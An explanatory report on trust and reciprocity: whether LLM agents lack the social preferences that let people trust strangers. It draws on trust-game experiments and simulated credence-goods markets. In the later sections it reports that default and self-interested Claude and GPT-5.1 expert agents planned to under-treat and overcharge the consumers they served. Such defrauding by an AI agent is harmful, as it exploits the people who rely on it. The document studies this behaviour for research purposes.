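# Do language-model agents lack the reciprocity that lets people trust strangers, and what does it do to cooperation?

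## The claim, and how people come to trust a stranger

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that makes decisions in a game, a market or a task, either for itself or on someone's behalf. Firms already offer such agents for shopping, tax questions and financial advice. As these agents spread, some will deal with one another, often in initial encounters, where neither has dealt with the other before or knows its record.

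People often trust a stranger before they have any evidence about that person, and the stranger often repays the trust even though nothing compels it. Economists explain this with social preferences, meaning that people care about others' payoffs or intentions as well as their own payoff. One such preference is reciprocity, the disposition to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, even when doing so lowers one's own payoff. Applied to an LLM agent, "preference" means a pattern in its choices, whether or not it has feelings.

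### Where the claim comes from

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets in which every buyer and seller was an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the sellers knew more than the buyers. They suggest in their introduction that agents might do better than people, because they could set prices and form expectations more strategically. Alternatively, agents "may lack the advantage of mutually beneficial (pro-) social preferences", and with it the human way of starting a reciprocal relationship through initial trust, which means making oneself vulnerable to a stranger's choice before having evidence about that stranger.

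This is a conjecture, made before any of the paper's results and supported unevenly by three citations. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran an online experiment with 3,552 people, in which ChatGPT made some participants' decisions for them. They studied how people react to an LLM, and state that the behaviour of LLMs is not their primary focus. Among other things, they found that people trust an LLM less. Judging by its title, the third citation, Erlei and Rau's *Betrayal Aversion in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), also concerns people interacting with an AI.

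The most relevant citation is Erlei (2025), *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. Erlei compared single-encounter markets made up of people, of LLMs, and of both. The all-human markets were generally more efficient, which he attributes to sellers who cared about their customers and buyers who trusted more. The conjecture seems to generalise that result.

Erlei and Meub's own simulations are also relevant to the claim, since trade often failed when their agents met only once. But the social preferences they wrote into some sellers' instructions were concerns for fairness and for the total payoff, neither of which is reciprocity.

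The claim also runs together three questions:

- Do LLM agents extend trust to a stranger?
- Do they repay trust when a stranger extends it to them?
- Do people trust them?

The three questions can have different answers. An agent could give money to strangers freely yet keep everything they give it, and people could avoid an agent that would have treated them honestly. An experiment on human reactions, like that of Dvorak and colleagues, provides evidence on the last question but almost none on the other two.

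### The trust game

Economists have a standard experiment for measuring how people extend and repay trust. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe called it the investment game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), and most later authors call it the trust game. Two anonymous players start with $10 each. The sender decides how much of their $10 to pass to the receiver, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver then decides how much to return, and the game ends.

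Suppose the sender passes $5. The receiver gets $15 on top of the original $10, so the sender now has $5 and the receiver has $25. If the receiver returns nothing, they finish with those amounts. If the receiver returns $10, both finish with $15, which is $5 more than they started with. The amount passed is the measure of trust, and the amount returned is the measure of trustworthiness. Being trustworthy here means not exploiting a party who has made itself vulnerable, even when you would benefit from it.

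If both players care only about money, and both know this, the sender passes nothing. The receiver moves last and gains nothing by returning money, so the sender expects none back. Both finish with $10, although they could have shared $40.

People do not play this way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, summarises the results for the original 32 pairs. Thirty of the 32 senders passed something, $5.16 on average, and five passed the whole $10. Of the 28 receivers who got more than a token amount, 12 returned a dollar or less and 12 returned more than the sender had passed. Senders who passed $5 got back $7.17 on average, but senders overall lost an average of about 50 cents. The procedure hid each player's choices completely, so no one could build a reputation, sign a contract or threaten revenge.

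A second group of players first read a report of what those 32 pairs had done. Senders in this group passed about as much as those in the first, $5.36 on average, but they gained an average of $1.10, whereas the first group's senders had lost 50 cents. The evidence that receivers repaid more is weak (significant only at the 10% level). Still, knowing how one's group behaves may affect repayment more than it affects trust, which would matter for any agent whose instructions describe what others usually do.

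The original experiment was small, but others have repeated it many times. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. According to *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015), senders in those replications passed an average of 50% of what they had, and receivers returned 37% of what was available to them. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in representative samples of adults in six rich countries, where the 7,236 participants passed 60% and returned 34%.

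Those averages imply that trust pays little. In many replications the receiver starts with nothing and can return only the tripled money, so the sender breaks even when the receiver returns a third of it. At 37%, a sender who passes $5 gets back $5.55. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006) cites a survey of the experiments that puts the return to trust at around zero, and concludes that people who saw trust purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. At least some senders are therefore motivated by something besides the hope of profit.

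Comparisons between an LLM agent's choices and these averages depend on how the human experiments were run. In the *Trust games* data, people pass less to a simulated counterpart than to a person, and less when the experimenter pays only a random selection of players. Students return less than other people. When an agent plays for imaginary money against another program, it is in a situation where people would probably also send less than the headline 50%.

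### Motives that produce the same act

At least four motives can lead a player to transfer $5, and we can't tell which from the transfer alone. Depending on the motive, we would expect the same player to act differently in other situations.

**Expectation of return.** A sender who cares only about money will still send some if the receiver seems likely enough to send back more. This requires a belief about the receiver but no social preference. It can explain why people send money but not why receivers return any, because a receiver in a single encounter can expect nothing in exchange.

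**Altruism.** An altruist values the other player's money for its own sake, whatever that player has done. In the simplest version, with m for my payoff, o for the other player's and a for the weight I give it:

U = m + a · o

Passing a dollar costs the sender $1 and gives the receiver $3, so the altruist passes money whenever a is above one third. Returning a dollar costs $1 and gives only $1, so the altruist returns money only if a is above one. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at half their own (a = 0.5) would pass all $10 as the sender and return nothing as the receiver. An efficiency-loving player, who wants the largest total however it is divided, has a equal to one. This player also passes everything but is indifferent to returning money, because that leaves the total unchanged. So generous sending is a poor predictor of how much an agent will return.

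**Inequity aversion.** An inequity-averse player dislikes differences between the two payoffs. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave the idea its usual form in 1999. For two players it reads:

U = m − α · max(o − m, 0) − β · max(m − o, 0)

The α term is the discomfort of having less than the other player, and the β term is the discomfort of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that having less hurts at least as much as having more (β is no greater than α) and that β lies between zero and one. If the receiver holds $25 and the sender holds $5, each dollar returned costs the receiver $1 and narrows the gap by $2. A receiver whose β is above one half therefore returns money until both have $15, which means giving back $10 on a transfer of $5. The formula predicts this return, which looks like gratitude, without any term for what the sender did or why.

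**Reciprocity to intentions.** Matthew Rabin proposed a model in 1993 in which players respond to how kindly they believe the other is treating them. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the approach in 2004 to games in which players move in turn, as they do in the trust game. In the two-player form of their model:

U = m + Y · κ · λ

Here κ is my kindness to you, λ is the kindness I believe you have shown me, and Y is how much I care about matching the two. Kindness is the payoff one player means to give the other, minus the midpoint between the most and the least that player could have given. Being kind to you raises my utility if I believe you were kind (λ above zero), and hurting you raises it if I believe you were unkind.

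In a simplified trust game, for example, the sender passes either $5 or nothing, and the receiver returns either $10 or nothing. Once the sender has passed the $5, the sender ends up with $15 if the receiver returns $10 and $5 if the receiver returns nothing. The midpoint is $10, so κ is +5 or −5. The value of λ depends on what the receiver thinks the sender expected. If the sender expected nothing back, passing the money was meant to leave the receiver with $25 rather than $10, so the midpoint is $17.50 and λ is 7.5. If the sender expected $10 back, it was meant to leave the receiver with only $15, so the midpoint is $12.50 and λ is 2.5.

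The receiver returns the money when 15 + 5Yλ exceeds 25 − 5Yλ, that is, when Yλ is above 1. This requires Y to exceed about 0.13 after a transfer that looked like a gift, and 0.4 after one that looked like an investment. If a computer made the transfer, the sender had no choice, so λ is zero and the receiver keeps everything. The inequity-averse receiver would have returned $10 in all three cases.

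### Separating the motives

James Cox built an experiment around these differences in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (2004). He compared the trust game with a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no move. In Cox's version, the experimenter still triples the transfer but the receiver cannot return anything, so whatever people still pass is unconditional giving, with no hope of repayment.

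*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses Cox's figures as its human benchmark. People passed an average of $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. The $2.4 difference, or 40% of the trust-game average, depended on the receiver being able to repay. People would have passed the other 60% anyway, so an observer who saw only the trust game would have mistaken the whole $6.0 for trust.

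Such giving doesn't depend on the tripling either. Lim and Yu describe a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with the ordinary dictator game, in which the recipient gets exactly the amount given. It found that 64% of people give something, and that those who do give 43% of the money on average.

Testing receivers requires a different control, which Cox included. The experimenter gives both players the balances that an earlier sender's choice produced, and the receiver decides how much to give. The present sender makes no choice. Altruism and inequity aversion depend only on the balances, so they predict the same transfer as in the trust game. Any extra amount that receivers return in the trust game is a response to the sender's choice to trust them.

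The simple models above make the following predictions when both players start with $10 and the experimenter triples the transfer.

| Motive | Sends if the receiver can repay | Sends if the receiver cannot repay | Repays a transfer the sender chose | Repays the same transfer made without the sender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | If expecting a profit | No | No | No |
| Altruism (a between 1/3 and 1) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
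| Inequity aversion (β above 1/2) | If expecting enough back | No | Yes, until payoffs are equal | Yes, until payoffs are equal |
| Reciprocity to intentions | If expecting enough back | No | Yes, if Y is high enough | No |

Real people mix these motives, and reciprocity may not be the strongest. Kovacs and colleagues had the same participants play a trust game, a dictator game and a game about contributing to a common fund, and choose among lotteries. Giving in the dictator game predicted trust better than anything else they measured, including the return people expected, and it predicted repayment better than their measure of reciprocity did. Still, it accounted for only 13% of the variation in sending and 10% in returning. Reciprocity did matter for repayment, especially after small transfers.

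They measured reciprocity only indirectly, by how far people matched others' contributions to the common fund, and their dictator game cannot distinguish altruism from a preference for equal shares. Even so, the result complicates the claim about LLM agents. If people trust strangers largely out of generosity or fair-mindedness, an agent could fall short of humans without lacking reciprocity in particular. Erlei and Meub's phrase "(pro-) social preferences" is broad enough to cover generosity and fair-mindedness as well as reciprocity.

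### Betrayal aversion

Betrayal aversion makes people less willing to trust. It means disliking a loss more when another person's breach of trust causes it than when chance does. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser tested for it in 2004 with two games that have identical payoffs. As Xie and colleagues describe the games, both players get $10 if the first player declines to trust. If the first player trusts, either both get $15, or the first player gets $8 and the other gets $22. The other player chooses between these two outcomes in the trust version, while a random draw decides in the chance version.

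The player names the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the risk. Someone who cares only about the average payoff needs 15p + 8(1 − p) to be at least 10, so p must be at least 2/7, or about 29%. People who dislike risk, or dislike ending up with $8 beside someone else's $22, will ask for a higher probability, but it should be the same in both versions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people asked for a higher probability when a person made the choice, and attributed the gap to a dislike of being betrayed.

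*What you don't know won't hurt you*, a later laboratory study, objects that loss aversion and other factors unrelated to betrayal could contribute to such gaps, and uses a new design meant to isolate betrayal. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo had people play a trust game with either a human or a machine that reproduced human choices at the same rates. People trusted the humans less, even after the analysis controlled for their beliefs and their attitude to unknown odds. This supports the idea that people dislike being let down by a person, apart from the loss itself.

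It also means that an agent without human social preferences is not necessarily less trusting. Lacking altruism would make it send less than people do, but lacking betrayal aversion would, other things equal, make it send more. Which effect is larger has to be tested.

### What a test has to show

Low trust or failed trade in a first encounter does not show that an agent lacks reciprocity. The agent may have misunderstood the rules, or it may correctly expect the other side to cheat. In a market, the posted prices may be so high that any sensible buyer would stay out. Asking the agent what it expects to get back, as Kovacs and colleagues asked their human participants, helps to distinguish a pessimistic belief from a missing preference for reciprocity. The dictator game, in which the receiver cannot repay, also helps. If an agent sends the same amount there as it does when the receiver can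 repay, its sending reflects generosity and is little evidence of trust.

In the ordinary trust game, the receiver's choices cannot show whether it is reciprocating. An agent that always splits the money evenly will return more after a large transfer than after a small one, so it will look trustworthy even though it is not responding to the sender's kindness. Cox's comparison tests for that response by giving the same agent the same balances twice, once because another player chose to trust it and once without anyone having made a choice. To conclude that reciprocity is missing, researchers would need to find that the agent returns about the same amount in both cases. They would also need enough games to detect a difference of the size people show, and a human group playing under the same instructions. If the agent returns nothing in either case, it also lacks generosity. If it returns half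 in both, it is generous without being reciprocal, and a stranger who trusted it would not lose money in this game.

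## Why trade with a better-informed seller depends on trust

In the trust game, the sender can count the money that comes back, but many buyers can't check what they got for their money. A car owner whose engine runs again can't tell whether a smaller repair would have fixed it, or whether the mechanic fitted the part on the bill. Economists call such a service a credence good, which means the seller, or expert, knows better than the buyer, or consumer, what the buyer needs. The usual examples are medicine, car repair and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

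*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a survey estimating that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The paper sets out a general model of markets in which sellers know more than buyers. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) turned that model into a laboratory experiment. The simulations with LLM agents by Erlei and by Erlei and Meub use almost the same numbers as the experiment.

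### The market and its three frauds

Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has a problem, which is big or small with probability 0.5 each, and doesn't know which. Trade then goes as follows:

1. Each expert posts a low price for a cheap treatment and a high price for an expensive one. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 11, and the high price can't be below the low one.
2. Each consumer sees all the prices and either chooses an expert or stays out. Staying out pays the consumer 1.6.
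3. The expert learns which problem the consumer has, gives one of the two treatments and charges one of the two prices. By this point the consumer can't refuse or go elsewhere.

The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only a small problem. The expensive treatment costs 6 and solves a small or a large problem. The consumer gets 10 if the problem is solved and nothing otherwise, but pays either way. An expert who attracts no consumers earns nothing.

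This gives an expert three ways to cheat. Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, which saves the expert 4 and costs the consumer 10. Over-treatment means giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, which wastes 4. Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and charging the high price, which moves money from the consumer to the expert without wasting any. The consumer can detect only under-treatment afterwards, because the problem is still there.

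A consumer who enters is in much the same position as the sender in the trust game. Some earlier market experiments used a trust game with only two choices for each player. Dulleck and colleagues describe that game as a special case of their own setup, one in which the only possible fraud is under-treatment.

Two rules can limit the cheating. Under verifiability, the consumer can see which treatment the expert gave, so the expert must charge that treatment's price and cannot overcharge. A mechanic who hands over the broken part offers something close to this. Under liability, the expert must solve the consumer's problem, which prevents under-treatment. Warranties work this way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that liability is hard to impose in medicine because a treatment can fail even when the doctor chose the right one.

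### What purely selfish experts would do

Suppose all eight players care only about their own average earnings, and all know this. Suppose also that an expert treats the consumer honestly when cheating would earn the expert the same amount.

With no rule, an expert earns the most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the high price. That treatment works only half the time, so the consumer earns 5 minus the high price on average. This beats 1.6 only if the high price is below 3.4, or at most 3 in whole numbers. Competition pushes the high price down to 3 but no further, because experts would earn nothing at 2. Consumers then earn 2 each and experts 1 each, for a total income of 12. If every consumer received the right treatment, each visit would create 10 minus an average cost of 4, and the total would be 24, so under-treatment halves the market's total income.

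Trade still occurs here partly because an idle seller earns nothing. In the 2011 experiment, an idle seller also received 1.6. When each consumer in that experiment had only one possible seller, a selfish seller would rather stay idle than charge 3 and earn 1, so the prediction was no trade.

Under verifiability, a selfish expert always gives the treatment with the larger markup (its price minus its cost), and consumers can work out which one that is from the posted prices. If the expensive treatment has the larger markup, they expect to receive it every time and to earn 10 minus its price. If the cheap one does, they expect to earn 5 minus its price. If the markups are equal, the expert gains nothing from giving the wrong treatment, so consumers expect honesty.

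Competition then favours equal markups. With a markup of 1 on the treatment that the expert actually sells, the best offers look like this:

- An expert who always gives the expensive treatment charges 7 for it, and the consumer earns 3.
- An expert who always gives the cheap treatment charges 3 for it, and the consumer earns 2.
- An expert with equal markups charges 3 and 7, and the consumer earns 10 minus an average price of 5, which is 5.

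Equal markups would raise the expert's profit even without competition. An expert who always sells the expensive treatment at 7 earns 1. If the expert instead charged 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, the consumer would still gain 3 on average, but the expert would earn 3, because treating honestly would save 4 on every small problem.

So equal markups signal honesty only in that they show the expert has no financial reason to cheat. They reveal nothing about the expert's character. The argument also assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that without this assumption, consumers could believe that experts with equal markups deliberately mistreat people, and the market could settle on other outcomes. They add that a slight feeling of guilt about giving the wrong treatment would have the same effect as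 the assumption.

Liability gives the same total for a different reason. The expert has to solve the problem, and over-treatment would only raise the expert's costs, so small problems get the cheap treatment and big problems get the expensive one. The expert still charges the high price every time, which makes it a flat fee in practice. The average cost is 4, competition brings the fee down to 5, and the consumer earns 5. Consumers with small problems pay too much for the treatment they get, but nothing is wasted and nobody is deterred from entering.

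| Rule | Frauds still possible | Predicted prices | Consumer earns | Expert earns | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | High price 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | Under-treatment, over-treatment | 3 and 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | Over-treatment, overcharging | High price 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Erlei and Meub derive the same predictions for a market that runs for 16 rounds, even if consumers can recognise the experts they have used before. A selfish expert has no reason to be honest in the last round. Consumers know this, so a good record earns the expert nothing in that round, and the expert has no reason to be honest in round 15 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

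Dulleck and colleagues reached a less bleak result for their own version, in which sellers compete, consumers can recognise them, and there is no rule. When several sellers charge the same price, a consumer loses nothing by returning to one who treated them well, even in the last round. The prospect of that reward can make it worthwhile for sellers to be honest earlier. They found additional equilibria in which some sellers charge 5 for the first nine rounds and give the right treatment often enough for consumers to enter.

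### How much trust a consumer needs

The examples so far assume that consumers know exactly what an expert will do. Consumers need trust when they think an expert might be honest but can't be sure. The market's payoffs determine how much trust they need. The calculation below uses those payoffs and is original to this report, not a result from the papers.

Suppose there is no rule and an expert is one of two types. An honest expert gives the right treatment and charges the matching price, so the consumer earns on average:

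H = 10 − (low + high)/2

A dishonest expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the high price, so the consumer earns on average:

F = 5 − high

If q is the chance that the expert is honest, the consumer should enter when qH + (1 − q)F is at least 1.6, which means:

q ≥ (1.6 − F)/(H − F)

At prices of 5 and 8, for example, H is 3.5 and F is −3. The consumer needs q to be at least 4.6/6.5, or about 71%.

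| Low and high price | Earned from an honest expert (H) | Earned from a dishonest expert (F) | Chance of honesty needed | Honest expert's profit per consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 7 | 2 | None | −1 |
| 4 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 12% | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 32% | 1 |
| 3 and 7 | 5 | −2 | 51% | 1 |
| 5 and 8 | 3.5 | −3 | 71% | 2.5 |
| 7 and 11 | 1 | −6 | Even certainty isn't enough | 5 |

A consumer who thinks 70% of experts are honest should therefore still stay out of the market at prices of 5 and 8, and even one who trusts experts completely should stay out at 7 and 11. To judge whether an LLM agent trusts experts in this market, we need to know the prices it faced as well as how often it entered.

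When customers can't verify which treatment they received, prices of 3 and 7 require much more trust than a flat price of 5. An honest expert earns the same either way, but a dishonest one can charge 7 for a treatment that costs 2.

The formula assumes that consumers care only about average earnings. Risk aversion and betrayal aversion would both raise the chance of honesty they need.

### When honest experts can't prove it

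In 1970, George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe how hidden differences between sellers can ruin a market. Only sellers know whether their cars are good, so buyers won't pay more than an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then withdraw, the average gets worse, and buyers offer less. Economists call this adverse selection.

The market with no rule and only selfish experts has a different problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare it to a "hidden action version" of Akerlof's model. All the experts are alike, so there are no honest ones to drive out. Consumers know that any expert will cheat, but they can't see the treatment, so they refuse to pay more than 3.

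Adverse selection arises when some experts are honest and consumers can't tell which. An honest expert can't stand out by posting different prices, because a dishonest one can copy them and earn more. At prices of 5 and 8, the honest expert earns 2.5 per consumer and the dishonest one earns 6. At any prices, the dishonest expert earns at least 2 more per consumer, because never giving the expensive treatment saves 2 on average.

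The outcome depends on how many experts are honest. If 60% are, consumers will refuse prices of 5 and 8 but accept 5 and 6, which require only a 47% chance that an expert is honest. Honest experts stay in business, but their profit falls from 2.5 to 1.5 per consumer because some other experts are dishonest. If fewer than 12% are honest, consumers will refuse even 4 and 4, the lowest prices that cover an honest expert's costs. They will still pay 3, but an honest expert then loses at least 1 per consumer. Unless honest experts care enough about their customers to work at a loss, they will leave the market to the dishonest ones.

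The two problems also have different remedies. If every expert cheats, learning about individual experts is useless, and only a rule or a change in the experts' motives will help. If some experts are honest, consumers also benefit from learning which ones, and an expert could stand out if it could credibly disclose its objectives.

### Social preferences in place of a rule

Human markets with no rule constraining sellers do better than predicted for selfish sellers. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, attribute this to sellers who care about their customers' payoffs. In their new experiments, sellers' choices of treatment revealed the kind of preferences they had. Fewer than a quarter behaved as the standard model assumes, putting their own money first and helping the customer when it cost them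 nothing. A large majority made choices consistent with either a preference for efficiency or a dislike of unequal payoffs.

The models of altruism and inequity aversion used for the trust game show how such preferences can replace a rule. At prices of 5 and 8, treating a big problem properly costs the expert 4 and benefits the consumer by 10, so an altruist will do it if the weight *a* they place on the consumer's money is above 0.4. Billing honestly for a small problem costs the expert 3 and benefits the consumer by 3, so an altruist will do it only if *a* is above 1. An altruist with *a* between 0.4 and 1 always solves the problem and always charges the high price, as a selfish expert does under liability. The consumer earns 2, which is still better than staying out.

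An altruist with a = 0.5 would return nothing in the trust game. The same person would be a safe but expensive mechanic. They would do the proper repair because it is worth far more to the customer than it costs to provide. An agent that fails to repay trust in the trust game may therefore still be trustworthy as a better-informed seller.

Inequity aversion can also produce honest billing. Kerschbamer and colleagues report that human sellers most often choose prices of 6 and 8. At these prices, an honest expert and the customer each earn 4 when the problem is small and 2 when it is big. An inequity-averse expert with β above one half would rather keep these equal shares than cheat.

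The same mix of preferences may explain why verifiability helped people much less than it should have. Kerschbamer and colleagues found that a minority of sellers were spiteful or competitive, and equal markups don't protect consumers from spite. At prices of 3 and 7, a spiteful seller can give the wrong treatment every time and still earn 1, while the consumer's average payoff falls from 5 to zero. Consumers who fear this have a reason not to trade even when markups are equal.

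People are not always honest either. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) reports an experiment in which experts faced a large penalty for leaving a problem unsolved but could lie about how serious it was. About 60% of experts exaggerated when they saw a mild problem, and only about 5% were always honest, even when honesty cost them money. Customers could refuse an offer after hearing the price, but they accepted roughly 80% of the high-priced ones. Despite the widespread overcharging, customers still gained on average.

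None of these mechanisms requires reciprocity. Kandul, Lanz and Reins (2023), in *Reciprocity and gift exchange in markets for credence goods*, tested for reciprocity by letting consumers offer the expert a gift before the diagnosis. Some gifts were unconditional, and others were payable only if the expert solved the problem. With either kind of gift, experts acted in the consumer's interest more often than with none. For big problems, however, only conditional gifts raised efficiency, and these work partly as payment for results.

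Kandul and colleagues also varied whether experts expected a gift. Experts treated consumers worse when an expected gift was withheld, but an unexpected gift had no effect. These experts seem to have punished a slight more readily than they rewarded a kindness. A consumer who just enters the market at the posted price gives the expert even less reason for gratitude, so honest treatment in a first encounter more likely comes from generosity and fair-mindedness than from gratitude.

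## Simulated markets in which language-model agents meet once

In two papers, LLM agents play every role in this market and meet only once. Erlei used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its October 2024 version. Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1, which is about a year newer. In both papers, trade mostly failed unless a liability rule forced experts to solve the consumer's problem. This fits the idea that agents lack whatever lets people trust strangers, but the prices at which consumers refused to trade suggest a narrower explanation.

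### How the agents played

Both papers used the costs and payoffs described above. The agents read instructions that called experts "Player A" and consumers "Player B", and answered comprehension questions. The experts posted their prices and then, before the consumers chose, decided for each of the four consumers which treatment they would give and which price they would charge if that consumer came.

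The researchers varied the rule (none, verifiability or liability) and the objective prompt, which is the sentence in an expert's instructions that states its goal. The goal was to maximise the expert's own payoff, to care only about fairness between the expert and the consumer, or to maximise their combined payoff. Default experts got no objective. Consumers never saw which prompt the experts had. Combining the three rules with the four prompt settings gave 12 conditions. Erlei ran 40 markets in each condition, and Erlei and Meub ran 50.

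### Who traded, and at what prices

Without liability, not one Claude consumer approached an expert in any of the 320 markets. With liability, every one of them did.

GPT-5.1 consumers also all entered under liability, but they sometimes entered without it. With no rule, almost all entered if the experts were efficiency-loving, and none entered otherwise. Under verifiability, all entered if the experts were default or efficiency-loving, and none entered otherwise.

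The table shows these choices alongside the experts' average prices and the chance of honesty that would justify entering at those prices. Neither paper calculates that chance, which is derived here from the entry threshold in the previous section. Under verifiability a dishonest expert can't overcharge, so the calculation assumes that such an expert always gives the cheap treatment at the low price.

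| Rule | Experts' objective | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: average prices | Honesty needed | Who entered | GPT-5.1: average prices | Honesty needed | Who entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Default | 4 and 5 | 29% | No one | 5 and 8 | 71% | No one |
| No rule | Self-interested | 5 and 8 | 71% | No one | 5 and 7 | 60% | No one |
| No rule | Inequity-averse | 6 and 8 | 77% | No one | 4 and 8 | 66% | No one |
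| No rule | Efficiency-loving | 4 and 8 | 66% | No one | 2 and 6 | 37% | Almost everyone |
| Verifiability | Default | 4 and 7 | 17% | No one | 4 and 7 | 17% | Everyone |
| Verifiability | Self-interested | 5 and 5 | 32% | No one | 5 and 9 | 53% | No one |
| Verifiability | Inequity-averse | 5 and 5 | 32% | No one | 6 and 8 | 65% | No one |
| Verifiability | Efficiency-loving | 4 and 8 | 20% | No one | 2 and 3 | None | Everyone |

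Default experts behaved much like self-interested ones. With no rule, both kinds of GPT-5.1 expert always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. They turned to under-treatment under verifiability and to overcharging under liability. Self-interested Claude experts did the same. Erlei writes in one place that default Claude experts have a "substantial tendency" to defraud consumers, but in another that they do so whenever they can.

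Self-interested GPT-5.1 experts cheated even when they had nothing to gain by it. Under verifiability, they posted prices of 5 and 9. These have equal markups, which should signal honesty in the standard theory, but the experts mostly planned to under-treat. Consumers who followed the theory would have entered and earned about nothing, so those who stayed out did better.

### The same market with people

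Erlei also ran the market with about 300 human experts and 300 consumers, recruited online in the United States. With no rule, 66% of consumers entered. Verifiability made no difference, and liability raised the share to just under 80%. Guaranteeing treatment therefore raised human entry by about 13 percentage points, compared with 100 points for Claude.

Human experts were far more honest than default agents. Only 15–20% chose to overcharge, although it was profitable and nobody could punish it. Regardless of the rule, about 30% planned to defraud at least one of their four consumers.

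Erlei reports that the human market earned 61% of the maximum income with no rule and 84% under liability. A market of agents earns 27% even if no one trades, since each consumer collects 1.6 for staying out. Under liability, where the agents didn't need to trust anyone, they earned 100% because none of them stayed out. With no rule, where they had to trust others, they did much worse than people.

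The human and agent consumers saw different offers, so the results don't by themselves show that people trusted and agents didn't. The three most common price pairs among human experts, chosen by nearly half of them, were 4 and 8, 3 and 7, and 2 and 6. A consumer who saw four experts drawn at random had roughly a 75% chance of seeing at least one who offered 3 and 7 or 2 and 6. Entering is worthwhile at those prices if the chance that the expert is honest is at least 51% and 37%, respectively. About 70% of experts planned to cheat no one, so entering was a good bet even for someone who wasn't unusually trusting. Even so, a third of the human consumers stayed out.

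Some of the gap therefore comes from the sellers, because human sellers asked for less trust and were more likely to deserve it. A researcher could measure the rest by showing LLM consumers the human sellers' prices. Neither paper includes this test.

The human sample was also selective. Participants had two attempts at fairly hard comprehension questions, and around 60% dropped out at that stage. Erlei needed this filter because the choices of a consumer who misreads the game aren't evidence about trust. But the human benchmark therefore describes people who understood the incentives well, who may not be typical of customers at a garage.

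### Did the agents lack trust or judge correctly?

Consumers facing default or self-interested experts were nearly always right to stay out. A GPT-5.1 consumer who went to a default expert at prices of 5 and 8 would have lost 3 on average, so consumers' distrust of default experts was accurate in the market with no rule.

Refusing to trade lowered consumers' payoffs when the experts were honest. Efficiency-loving Claude experts posted prices of 4 and 8 and would have treated consumers honestly, which was worth 4 to a consumer on average, but every consumer refused and took 1.6. GPT-5.1 consumers also refused inequity-averse experts who posted 4 and 8. But the experts' objectives were hidden, so these consumers could not know they were facing an honest expert. A selfish expert at those prices would have left them with an average loss of 3, so a cautious person might well have refused too.

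The thresholds indicate roughly how much honesty the consumers expected. With no rule, GPT-5.1 consumers accepted 2 and 6, which requires a 37% chance of honesty, and refused 4 and 8, which would require 66%. They also refused 5 and 7 (60%) and, under verifiability, 5 and 9 (53%). If they were maximising their average earnings and held the same belief about every expert, they put the chance of honesty between 37% and 53%. A single belief in that range accounts for all eight GPT-5.1 results in the table.

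A consumer who expected about half of experts to be honest would have been right across the whole experiment, because two of the four objective prompts produced mostly honest experts and the other two produced mostly dishonest ones.

I wouldn't rely much on the exact range, because the prices are averages. Consumers needed only one good offer out of four, and they probably took the cheapest. Erlei and Meub report that efficiency-loving experts consistently lost money, whereas an honest expert charging exactly 2 and 6 would break even. The offers that consumers accepted were therefore probably lower, and at 2 and 5, for example, the threshold is only 25%. The upper end may also be too high, since consumers who stayed out had refused even the cheapest of the four offers. Risk aversion has the opposite effect, because a consumer who dislikes gambling can refuse 5 and 9 while thinking that most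 experts are honest.

Erlei and Meub prefer a simpler explanation, that the consumers looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives behind them. This fits the table equally well. Without liability, the price pairs that GPT-5.1 consumers accepted all average 5.5 or less, and those they refused all average 6 or more. Default experts under verifiability provide the best evidence for this view. At prices of 4 and 7, an expert earns more from the cheap treatment. A consumer who worked through the incentives would expect to be under-treated half the time and earn 1 on average, and so would stay out, but all the GPT-5.1 consumers entered.

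Price alone can't explain why consumers refused to enter, though. Under liability, which guarantees proper treatment, default GPT-5.1 experts charged a flat 8, more than the average of any pair of prices that consumers had refused. Every consumer paid it, for a gain of 2 instead of the 1.6 from staying out. With no rule, the average high price was never above 8, so a consumer who expected to be overcharged but properly treated would also have expected to gain at least 2 by entering. The consumers who refused must have been worried about under-treatment, or have applied some rule of thumb that changes when treatment is guaranteed.

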